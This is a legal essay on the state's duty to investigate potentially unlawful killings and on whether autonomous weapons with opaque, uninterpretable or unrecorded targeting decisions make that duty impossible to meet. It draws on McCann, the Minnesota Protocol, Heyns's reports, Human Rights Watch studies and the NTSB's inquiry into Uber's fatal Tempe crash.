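# The Duty to Investigate Unlawful Killings and Opaque Autonomous Weapons

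## What the duty to investigate a killing requires

International human rights law obliges a state to investigate when it may have killed someone unlawfully. Lawyers call this the duty to investigate, or the procedural limb of the right to life, because it governs what a state does after a death rather than whether it may kill. Courts developed it in cases about deaths in custody and shootings by soldiers and police. Some lawyers and campaigners now apply it to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They argue that if nobody can reconstruct or explain why such a weapon chose its target, the state cannot carry out the investigation the law requires, and so may not use the weapon. The strength of that argument depends first on how much the law requires of an investigation.

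The two most relevant treaties do not mention a duty to investigate killings. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 United Nations treaty, forbids arbitrary deprivation of life and requires the law to protect the right to life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) requires the same legal protection and permits lethal force only when it is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone against unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection.

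The duty to investigate is an inference from these texts. For the ICCPR, the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, drew this inference in *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 interpretation of Article 6. The Committee treats investigation as implicit in a state's duty to protect life. Two other provisions reinforce the duty to investigate. Article 2(1) requires states to ensure the Covenant's rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, and Article 2(3) requires them to give victims of violations an effective remedy. A family can hardly obtain a remedy if the state calls a killing lawful without investigating it. General comments carry weight as interpretations, but they do not bind states as the treaty does.

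For the ECHR, the inference goes back to a judgment about three deaths in Gibraltar.

### The Gibraltar shootings

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) concerned an operation against the Provisional IRA, the armed group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland. In early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities learned that the IRA planned an attack in Gibraltar, probably on the soldiers parading at the changing of the guard on Tuesdays. Britain sent members of the SAS, an army special forces unit, to help the local police arrest the bombers. At a briefing around midnight on 5 March, the soldiers heard that they should expect a car bomb and that the suspects could set it off by radio at the press of a button, and might well do so if confronted.

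The next afternoon three suspects, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, met near a white Renault that Savage had parked where the parade assembled. The soldier who advised on bomb disposal looked at the car from outside for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a newish car and reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule a bomb out. The soldiers following the suspects were told that there was definitely a bomb. At 3.40 pm the police commissioner handed control to the military, and within about eight minutes four soldiers had shot all three suspects dead at close range. They testified that they had seen hands move as if towards a detonator. Sixteen bullets hit Savage. The suspects had no weapons or detonator, and the Renault held no bomb. Two days later Spanish police found the actual bomb in a car in Marbella. It contained 64 kg of Semtex and had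 timers rather than a radio trigger.

A coroner's inquest sat in Gibraltar for nineteen days that September and heard seventy-nine witnesses, including the soldiers. The jury returned a verdict of lawful killing by nine to two. When the families took the case to Strasbourg, they complained about the inquest as well as the shootings. They said that the police had not followed normal procedures at the scene, that the jury came from a garrison town, that the families had no legal aid, and that government certificates had kept some matters, including the soldiers' training, out of evidence.

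On this complaint, the Court reasoned in paragraph 161 that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be "ineffective, in practice" without some procedure for reviewing whether their use of lethal force was lawful. Article 2 obliges the state to protect life, and Article 1 obliges it to secure the Convention's rights to everyone within its jurisdiction. Together, these articles require by implication "some form of effective official investigation" when state agents kill.

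The United Kingdom won on this point. The Court declined to prescribe a form for investigations and held that the inquest's alleged shortcomings had not substantially hampered a thorough, impartial and careful examination. The inquest satisfied the duty despite a real gap. Later in the same judgment, the Court remarked that the certificates had prevented detailed inquiry into how the soldiers had trained, which plainly troubled it.

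Britain lost on the killings themselves, by ten votes to nine, because the majority found a breach in the planning and control of the operation. The majority and the dissenting judges agreed that the soldiers' decision to fire was not a breach, since the soldiers honestly believed, for what seemed good reasons at the time, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion. The majority found that the authorities had the suspects' names, aliases and photographs but let them cross the border. The authorities also made too little allowance for error, including the possibility that the three had come only on reconnaissance, two days before the parade. And they presented a series of working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties, even though the soldiers were trained to keep shooting until the suspect was dead.

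The nine dissenters thought this relied on hindsight. In their view, the authorities had only partial information, an arrest at the border might have failed for lack of evidence, and it would have been reckless not to assume the worst.

The dispute was about decisions made well before the shooting. The soldiers could explain their actions, and their explanations cleared them. The case against the state rested on what its planners had assumed, failed to check and passed on. The evidence for that came from briefings, operational orders and the testimony of the people who ran the operation.

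### The Minnesota Protocol

The Court left open what an effective investigation involves. The fullest answer is *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The first version dates from 1991 and takes its name from the Minnesota lawyers' group that led the drafting. In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, began a revision with OHCHR, and a group of legal and forensic experts worked on it for two years. Heyns explained in Just Security's *Restating the Law on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* that forensic doctors regarded the old text as the gold standard, but that it predated DNA evidence and its legal section was underdeveloped.

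Experts wrote the Protocol, and no state is a party to it. Heyns based its legitimacy on the wide acceptance of the first version and the expertise of the second version's drafters. Several states commented on drafts, but OHCHR prints a disclaimer that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the UN or its members. The Protocol's legal force comes largely from the judgments and treaty provisions in its footnotes and from General comment 36, in which the Human Rights Committee tells states that they should investigate in accordance with it. Anyone who wants to show that a weapon is unlawful because it prevents compliance with a paragraph of the Protocol therefore has to trace that paragraph to a treaty.

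Under paragraphs 15 to 19, the duty arises when a state knows or should have known of a potentially unlawful death. Reasonable allegations are enough, and nobody has to file a complaint. A state that caused a death, or is suspected of causing it, must investigate even if nobody suspects that the killing was unlawful. This applies in peacetime and, during armed conflict, to every death outside the conduct of hostilities, meaning the fighting itself as opposed to detention or policing. A death in custody creates a presumption that the state is responsible. The duty also covers killings by private individuals. If several states may have contributed to a death, the duty binds each of them, which could matter when one state supplies a weapon and another fires it. The Human Rights Committee also calls for an investigation when potentially lethal force seriously endangered a life, even if nobody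 died.

Paragraphs 22 to 33 set out four qualities that an investigation must have. It must be prompt, though not rushed, and the duty to investigate does not lapse over time. It must be effective and thorough, so investigators need at least the legal power to compel witnesses and demand evidence, along with money and qualified experts. It must be independent of the suspected unit and its chain of command, and impartial, so investigators must pursue evidence that clears people as well as evidence that incriminates them. It must also be transparent, which means that the state discloses the investigation's existence, procedure and findings, with their factual and legal basis, and lets relatives take part. A state may withhold sensitive information about military operations or intelligence sources where strictly necessary, but never in a way that conceals a victim's fate or results in impunity.

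Paragraph 25 contains the minimum tasks. Investigators must take "all reasonable steps" to:

1. identify the victim or victims;
2. recover and preserve material that bears on the cause of death, the identity of the perpetrators and the circumstances;
3. find possible witnesses and obtain their evidence;
4. determine the cause, manner, place and time of death and all the surrounding circumstances, distinguishing natural death, accident, suicide and homicide;
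5. determine who was involved in the death and what responsibility each of them bears.

A footnote to the second task extends it to digital evidence on phones, computers, cameras and other electronic devices, presumably including a weapon's own logs. Paragraph 26 widens the investigation, much as *McCann* did. Investigators should look beyond the direct perpetrator to others responsible for the death, including complicit officials in the chain of command. They should also identify any failure to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of preventing the death, and any policies or systemic failures that may have contributed to it.

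None of this expressly concerns why a person or machine selected the victim. General comment 36 comes closer, because in it the Human Rights Committee says that states need to take appropriate measures to establish the truth about the events, including "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals" and the procedures their forces used before, during and after the killing. This phrase, more than anything in paragraph 25, makes an inexplicable targeting decision a legal problem.

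The extent of the problem depends on the words "all reasonable steps" in paragraph 25. They create what lawyers call an obligation of means, a duty to take all reasonable steps towards a result, rather than an obligation of result, which a state breaches if the result isn't achieved. Investigators can therefore comply without ever identifying the killer, provided they search properly, but they breach the duty if they fail to interview available witnesses, even if the truth later comes out some other way. The same standard applies in wartime. OHCHR quotes *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), a case about a death in Iraq, in which the European Court accepted that armed conflict may obstruct investigators but still required them to take "all reasonable steps".

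Some passages of the Protocol appear stricter. An investigation must be "capable of" ensuring accountability and leading to the identification of those responsible, and under paragraph 26 it "must determine" whether a breach of the right to life occurred. Taken literally, "must determine" would make every unsolved death a violation, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 25. The more natural reading is that an inquiry must have the independence, powers and expertise it would need to succeed. That reading does not settle whether an inquiry is "capable" of success when the state has chosen a weapon that makes success impossible from the start.

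The European Court of Human Rights' findings on flight MH17, the airliner that a Buk missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, illustrate how a state can breach this duty. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the faults the judges found in Russia's investigation concerned its conduct. Russia had run piecemeal inquiries to deflect blame onto Ukraine, disclosed fabricated information, and refused the international investigation team's requests for legal assistance.

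### Deaths in the conduct of hostilities

Armed forces would use autonomous weapons mainly in combat, where the Protocol sets a weaker rule. Heyns wrote in Just Security that the Protocol deals primarily with investigations outside the conduct of hostilities. Paragraph 20 keeps the general principles in place during armed conflict, but investigators must read them in light of the circumstances and of international humanitarian law, which governs whom and what armed forces may attack and what precautions they must take. If constraints such as a lack of access to the place where people died prevent a state from following the guidance, it should record those constraints and explain them publicly.

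Paragraph 21 sets out escalating duties. When an attack appears to have caused casualties, the state should conduct a post-operation assessment to establish the facts, "including the accuracy of the targeting". If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must conduct a full investigation and prosecute those responsible. If a death may have resulted from a breach of humanitarian law that falls short of a war crime, perhaps a careless failure to take a feasible precaution, the minimum is "further inquiry", unless humanitarian law requires something more formal. Evidence of unlawful conduct calls for a full investigation whenever it is found.

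Under this scheme, many deaths in battle will never trigger the five tasks of paragraph 25, because an assessment can stop if it finds that the strike was accurate and sees no sign of illegality. Autonomous weapons fit the scheme a little awkwardly. A strike is accurate if it hits the intended target, but the operators of such a weapon may have specified only a kind of target and an area. Going beyond the assessment also requires suspicion or evidence of illegality, and a force that cannot tell why its weapon fired may never find any.

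The Human Rights Committee takes a firmer position. In paragraph 64 of General comment 36, it holds that Article 6 continues to apply in armed conflict, including to the conduct of hostilities, and that states "must" investigate alleged or suspected violations there in accordance with the relevant international standards. States "should, in general", also disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify military targets, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. Declaring an emergency does not allow a state to weaken its duty to investigate.

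This is closer to paragraph 21 than it looks. The standards the Committee refers to include the Minnesota Protocol, which has a weaker rule for hostilities. The Committee also accepts that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law is, in general, not arbitrary, so a lawful strike leaves no violation to suspect. General comment 36 does add an expectation of disclosure, although its wording, "should, in general", makes this a strong recommendation. A state that cannot explain how its weapon identified a target will struggle to meet that expectation.

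### Killings abroad

A state owes the duty to people within its jurisdiction, but its weapons often kill people outside its borders. The Human Rights Committee interprets jurisdiction under the ICCPR broadly, to cover everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life a state exercises power or effective control. This includes people outside any territory the state controls if its military activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", as a deliberate air strike ordinarily would.

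The European Court of Human Rights has been less consistent. *Jaloud*, which Khairullin excerpts for a Red Cross casebook in *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands*, arose from a shooting at a checkpoint in south-eastern Iraq in April 2004. A Dutch lieutenant fired 28 rounds at a car that had sped through the checkpoint, and Iraqi guards may have fired too. A passenger, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died. The Netherlands argued that authority in the area lay with the occupying powers, the United States and Britain. The Court held that the Netherlands had jurisdiction because it had kept full command of its troops and had asserted control over people passing through the checkpoint. The judges also found unanimously that the Netherlands had breached its duty to investigate, as the Court announced in *Netherlands accountable for inadequate investigation into fatal shooting of civilian in Iraq* (2014).

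The European Court of Human Rights treated open battle differently in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), about the five-day war of August 2008. It held that fighting between enemy forces for control of an area "in a context of chaos" excludes jurisdiction over the people caught up in it. A commentator on the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2025) thought the judgment deserved the wide criticism it received for putting battlefield conduct beyond the reach of human rights law. In July 2025 the Court reached a different conclusion about Russia's attacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2022. It found that extensive, strategically planned attacks, carried out to gain control of territory and people, were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos", and that the individuals they affected fell within Russia's jurisdiction. The Court distinguished the Georgian case and did not overrule it, so people caught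 up in a short, confused clash may still fall outside a state's jurisdiction.

Even then, the duty to investigate can still apply. Three months later, in *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights again found that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of fighting in 2008. But it held that Russia had breached the duty by failing to effectively investigate the death of a photojournalist in that fighting. Russia's jurisdiction over the area began after the hostilities ended.

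### Autonomous weapons and opaque decisions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns called them "lethal autonomous robotics" in a 2013 report. The Human Rights Committee uses the term "autonomous weapon systems" without defining it, and opposes developing and operating them unless their use has been shown to conform with Article 6. A munition that circles over an area and dives on whatever its software classifies as an enemy radar is autonomous in the sense used here, but a drone that a pilot steers onto a car by remote control is not, however advanced it is. A targeting decision is opaque if an investigator cannot reconstruct or explain its basis for any reason, such as a lost record or a neural network that nobody can interpret. This opacity concerns only the machine's choice, so investigators may know who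 died, when, from which munition and on whose order, and still be unable to explain why the software picked that person.

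## The argument that opaque weapons make the duty impossible to meet

Lawyers and campaigners made parts of this argument in texts written between 2013 and 2026, but no single author makes all of it. Most of the texts discuss who could be held accountable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, and few discuss what an investigator could find out about such a killing. The usual starting point is a few paragraphs by Christof Heyns.

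### Heyns on responsibility

The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) was the first full report on these weapons to the UN Human Rights Council. Paragraphs 75 to 81 start from the premise that the prospect of being held responsible deters people from breaking the law. A robot has no moral agency, so holding it responsible would make no sense. Heyns therefore listed the humans who might be held responsible instead: programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders.

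Heyns doubted that even commanders, who seemed the most promising candidates for responsibility, would understand a robot's complex programming well enough to justify criminal liability. The law already holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known what was planned and failed to prevent or punish it, and a robot might seem comparable to a subordinate. Programmers and manufacturers might have to pay damages under product liability law, but national courts had hardly tested that law on robots. Many people help build such a machine, and probably none of them understands how all its components interact. Victims would also have to sue from another country, often without the money to do so. Heyns named political leaders as candidates too but did not discuss them separately.

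In paragraph 80, he concluded that there will be a "responsibility vacuum" if none of the candidates is suitable. He wrote that if a weapon's nature makes it impossible ever to hold anyone responsible for what it does, people should regard it as an "abhorrent weapon" and its use as both unethical and unlawful. The footnote to that sentence cites two works of ethics, including Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots*, but no treaty or judgment.

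These paragraphs are about responsibility and do not mention the duty to investigate by name. Heyns thought technology might make a robot's choices easier to reconstruct, and he did not argue that reconstruction would be hard. In paragraph 81 he suggested requiring the weapons to carry recording devices and having someone review all the footage after every lethal use, whoever the victim was. In combat this would be stricter than the later Minnesota Protocol, which allows an inquiry to end with a brief assessment. Earlier in the report he noted that robots can leave a digital trail, which might allow closer scrutiny than soldiers often receive. He did warn that a human supervisor might have no practical access to the information behind a robot's decisions, but there he was concerned with whether the supervisor could override the robot in time.

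Heyns also suggested assigning responsibility in advance, splitting it among several people, amending the rules on command responsibility, and relying more on state responsibility. He asked for national moratoria rather than a permanent ban, and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy the weapons.

### Accountability as part of the right to life

Over the next four years Heyns tied this concern about responsibility to the right to life. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the special rapporteurs' texts, reprints his main statements. In May 2014 he spoke in Geneva to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. He told them that when there is reason to believe a death was unlawful, a lack of accountability for that death is itself a violation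 of the right to life. Roughly the same standard triggers the duty to investigate. In April 2015 he returned with a narrower claim, that a lack of accountability for a violation is a further violation. He added that "meaningful responsibility depends on meaningful control", so if nobody meaningfully controls a weapon, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

In a 2016 report to the UN General Assembly, Heyns wrote of the "procedural component of the right to life, namely accountability", and warned that autonomous weapons might leave it unmet when targeting went wrong. Lawyers normally use "procedural" for the duty to investigate, so his idea of accountability was already close to that duty. The link is clearest in a footnote to his 2017 paper, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. The paper divides the right to life into a ban on arbitrary killing and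 a requirement of accountability when such killing occurs. The footnote cites *Kaya v. Turkey* (1998), in which the European Court of Human Rights faulted an inadequate investigation into a killing, and paragraph 161 of *McCann*, where the Court first derived the duty to investigate.

The footnote cites *McCann*, which does not fully support the sentence above it. In that case the Gibraltar inquest satisfied the duty, although it ended in a verdict of lawful killing and nobody was punished. The judgment therefore shows that a state must inquire into a killing, but not that there must always be someone the state can punish.

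The later argument depends on an idea in the same article. Heyns accepted that accountability often fails in practice, but thought it important that it be possible in principle. On this view, a weapon that makes every inquiry fail is a different kind of problem from a badly run inquiry.

### Policing

Heyns worried about police as well as military use of these weapons. Common Dreams (2014) reported that he warned a General Assembly committee that if officers were less personally involved in using force, it would be unclear who was responsible when things went wrong. Heyns (2016) concluded in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

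An unexplained choice of target is a greater legal problem for police than for soldiers. In combat, soldiers may attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces. Police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Heyns told the 2014 meeting that this requires a separate assessment each time police use force against an individual. He added that self-defence could not justify a police robot's use of deadly force, because the law does not allow killing to protect a machine. An investigator who cannot learn what threat the machine detected may therefore lack the fact that decides whether the killing was lawful, unless witnesses or video supply it.

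Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, called the human rights side of the subject "largely unexplored". He argued that human rights law requires states to be more transparent about how they develop automated systems, but doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, expected police use of autonomous weapons to be as secretive as the use of armed drones had been. Secrecy is a different obstacle from opacity, because a government can choose to disclose what it knows but cannot disclose the reason for a weapon's action if nobody can find it.

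### Human Rights Watch and the right to a remedy

The campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have twice examined autonomous weapons under human rights law. The relevant chapter of the earlier study, *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), is about the right to a remedy in Article 2(3) of the ICCPR. It cites the Human Rights Committee's General comment No. 31, under which states must investigate alleged violations and failing to do so can be a separate breach of the treaty.

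The chapter then considers who could be punished or sued. A commander might be unable to foresee what the weapon would do, and could not punish it afterwards. Programmers and manufacturers might be unable to foresee it either, and American law largely protects defence contractors from suits over their designs. It shields suppliers of equipment built to reasonably precise specifications that the government approved, provided they disclosed the dangers they knew of. It also removes any duty of care towards people against whom the military directs authorised force. The chapter quotes Heyns's "abhorrent weapon" sentence in support. It does not argue that investigators would be unable to establish what had happened.

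Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeats most of this and adds a claim about deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The report says that nobody can currently examine and document the steps by which such a system reaches a decision, which is why people call these systems "black boxes". It argues that operators would therefore not understand the weapon and could not predict or prevent harmful results, so the rules on command responsibility would not apply to them. It also says that the lack of explainability would interfere with the right to a remedy.

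This chapter covers both the duty to investigate and the black box but does not connect them. It uses the black box mainly to show that an operator could not have foreseen a killing. An investigator examines a single decision after the killing, perhaps with access to the sensor data and software. A decision that was unpredictable beforehand can still be explained later.

Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty, which at least 129 countries have said they are willing to negotiate. It would ban autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. Neither category depends on whether the weapon's decisions can be explained.

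### General comment 36

The Human Rights Committee addresses autonomous weapons in paragraph 65 of General comment 36, directly after its passage on investigating deaths in armed conflict. It says that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. The Committee opposes such weapons, in war and in peace, unless their use has been shown to be lawful. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024) point out in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* that this is not a categorical ban.

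Paragraph 65 mentions legal responsibility but not investigation. Still, the Committee reads a duty to investigate into Article 6, so a state that has to show conformity with that article should arguably show that it could investigate the deaths its weapon causes. The Committee does not draw this inference itself, though it is a fairly short one. The state would then have to address the question before anyone has died.

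### The duty to investigate applied directly

Akkuş (2022) makes the argument most directly in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, an article on police use of autonomous weapons. Positive obligations are duties to act to protect a right, as opposed to duties not to violate it. In a section on the duty to investigate, Akkuş writes that if a human operator could not determine why a weapon had acted as it did, this would breach the procedural obligation under the right to life. The weapon's performance "would need to be legible" for the obligation to be met.

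This is a claim about investigation itself, but Akkuş makes it in two sentences and cites no judgment for it. The cases in that section support the general content of the duty. One of them, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Pueblo Bello Massacre v. Colombia* (2006), supports the rule that the duty is one of means, not of result. Akkuş does not explain how a state that took every reasonable step could still breach the duty merely because the answer was unobtainable.

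Like Heyns, Akkuş thinks the weapons might also improve investigations, since they could carry "black box technology" that records data for later analysis. Here "black box" means something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which is nearly the opposite of what Human Rights Watch means by it. A weapon could be a black box in both senses if it kept a complete record of its sensor readings and outputs but nobody could explain how the readings led to the outputs.

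Akkuş treats individual responsibility as a separate problem. An operator may be unable to understand or explain what the weapon did, and a state that fails to establish clear lines of responsibility may breach the procedural obligation for that reason too. That wording comes from *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), a case about a siege at a school where terrorists held hundreds of people hostage. Akkuş concludes that states cannot meet their positive obligations under the right to life when they use autonomous weapons, but elsewhere calls a complete ban unrealistic and prefers rules that vary with the degree of human control.

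### Drones that nobody can observe

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes about actual deaths, whereas the writers discussed so far were mostly imagining future weapons. He wrote in November 2026, the week before governments were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. About two years earlier, a swarm of ten autonomous drones had killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

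Castellanos-Jankiewicz claims that when electronic jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, nobody can verify what the drone "saw or targeted", even after the strike. This opacity comes from a missing record, which is a different cause from the one Human Rights Watch describes, and it would arise even if the software were simple enough for anyone to follow. A recorder that survived the explosion might solve the problem, but it would not make a neural network intelligible.

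He uses the claim to argue about liability. International criminal law requires intent, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact. He wants a treaty that imposes obligations on states and liability on manufacturers. He does not mention the duty to investigate. His own account of the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that "impossible" is too strong as a general rule, since forensic analysis established that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip.

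### The argument in six steps

Put together, these sources yield the following argument.

1. A state must investigate killings that may be unlawful. Human Rights Watch and Akkuş both say this, and the Human Rights Committee and the European Court have established it.
2. The investigation must be capable of establishing the circumstances of the death, whether it was lawful and who was responsible. Akkuş says so on the strength of the human rights courts' case law, and the Minnesota Protocol contains similar requirements.
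3. An opaque targeting decision prevents investigators from establishing these things. Akkuş comes closest to saying this. Human Rights Watch and Castellanos-Jankiewicz each supply a reason to believe it, uninterpretable software in one case and lost data in the other, but they apply it to liability and remedies. As a claim about all three things an investigation must establish, it is partly a reconstruction.
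4. So no effective investigation of such a killing is possible. This follows from steps 2 and 3. Akkuş goes further and says that the state would be in breach.
5. A state may not adopt a means of killing that puts its duty to investigate out of reach. This is a reconstruction, because none of these sources states it outright.
6. So a state may not use weapons whose targeting decisions are opaque. This too is a reconstruction. Heyns reached a similar conclusion about weapons that make responsibility impossible, and Human Rights Watch wants a ban on other grounds.

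The argument depends heavily on step 5. Without it, the first four steps show at most that a state would fail in its duty each time an opaque weapon caused a suspicious death, not that the weapon is unlawful before anyone fires it.

The nearest support is paragraph 80 of Heyns's 2013 report, if "investigation" is substituted for "responsibility". His later remark that accountability must be possible in principle also offers some support, as does the Human Rights Committee's demand that states establish conformity with Article 6 in advance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions may provide a procedure for applying such a rule. It requires the states that have joined the Protocol to check whether a new weapon would breach the Protocol or "any other rule of international law". Heyns suggested in 2014 that these words could include human rights law. If he was right, the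 officials who review a weapon would have to ask whether their government could investigate the deaths it caused. It would still be unclear what the law requires them to do if their government could not.

Basing the argument on investigation instead of responsibility also changes which weapons it covers. A munition that searches for targets on its own for days but keeps a complete, readable log could fail Heyns's test of meaningful human control and pass one based on investigation. Conversely, an officer may approve each strike from a list that an uninterpretable model has drawn up. This is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but if the officer can say only that the model recommended the target, the reason for choosing that person is just as hard to find.

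## What investigators can recover after an autonomous weapon kills

Step 3 of the argument, that an opaque decision prevents an effective investigation, is a factual claim. A decision can be opaque because the software is uninterpretable, data has been lost, information is kept secret, or investigators are unsure what kind of weapon fired. These problems obstruct different parts of an investigation and have different remedies.

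### Four causes of opacity

A decision may be opaque because a learned model made it. Such a model learns to recognise a tank through training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs are mostly right. Engineers do not write the rules it uses. An investigator could read every weight and repeat every calculation without finding a reason that a person could assess.

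A decision may also be opaque because no record survives of what the weapon sensed, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz claims happens with jammed drones.

Sometimes a record of the weapon's decision exists and someone withholds it as a military or commercial secret. The decision is then opaque to the victim's family or a foreign prosecutor, but not to whoever holds the record. If the state whose weapon killed has the record, it can hardly claim that it cannot investigate for lack of one.

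Finally, investigators may not know whether the weapon acted autonomously. The best-known example comes from the Libyan civil war. The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which government forces routed Khalifa Haftar's troops. According to the panel, armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes at its target, "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The ICRC reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

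The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon attacked anyone, despite the stir it caused about killer robots. The "or" leaves open which machines attacked, and the remark about programming describes only a capability. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The trade magazine Aviation Week found that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. Anonymous sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said that the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. A Turkish defence official also denied the claim, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Without data from a drone or its control station, an outsider cannot tell which account is correct.

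There is similar doubt about the deaths of Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats as established. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes what is probably the same incident, a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, but still qualifies its account with "if confirmed".

The table rates how much each cause obstructs the five tasks in paragraph 25 of the Minnesota Protocol. The ratings are rough judgments for a strike that leaves bodies, fragments and some witnesses.

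| Cause of opacity | Identify victims | Preserve evidence | Find witnesses | Establish cause and circumstances | Establish who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model nobody can interpret | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| No surviving sensor record | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Record withheld | No | Yes, for outsiders | Partly, for outsiders | Partly, for outsiders | Yes, for outsiders |
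| Autonomy uncertain | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

An uninterpretable model hinders investigators less than the other obstacles do, although it is discussed the most. It prevents them from learning why the software picked a particular target and makes it harder to show what the operators could have foreseen. Uncertainty about whether the weapon acted autonomously is a bigger obstacle to showing foreseeability, because investigators don't know whether to look for a person who chose the victim or for the people who configured and launched a machine that did.

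### The Tempe crash

Perhaps the most instructive inquiry into a death caused by faulty machine recognition concerns a road accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an employee behind the wheel when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated.

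Uber gave investigators the trip data and played back the sensor recordings. The investigators used these to build a timeline, which they published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
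| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
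| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's history and treated it as new. Without a measured direction of travel, the software assumed that the object was stationary or would follow its lane. A woman walked across the road for more than five seconds, but the software treated her as a series of separate objects and did not predict until the last moments that she would enter the car's path.

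By then the car could avoid the woman only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any such braking, to prevent violent stops for false alarms. If a collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The employee began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck her at 39 mph.

None of this explains why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB gives two accounts that are not quite consistent. In one passage, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the designers had not allowed for jaywalking. In another, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but would not predict that they would cross, and it misclassified her because identifying objects is difficult. The second account merely restates that the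 classifier made a mistake. So the inquiry did not explain the kind of decision that worries Human Rights Watch.

Investigators still learned a lot about responsibility. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, yet its software did not account for them. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, without fully replacing it. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and the autumn before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. It rarely checked the video it recorded of its operators.

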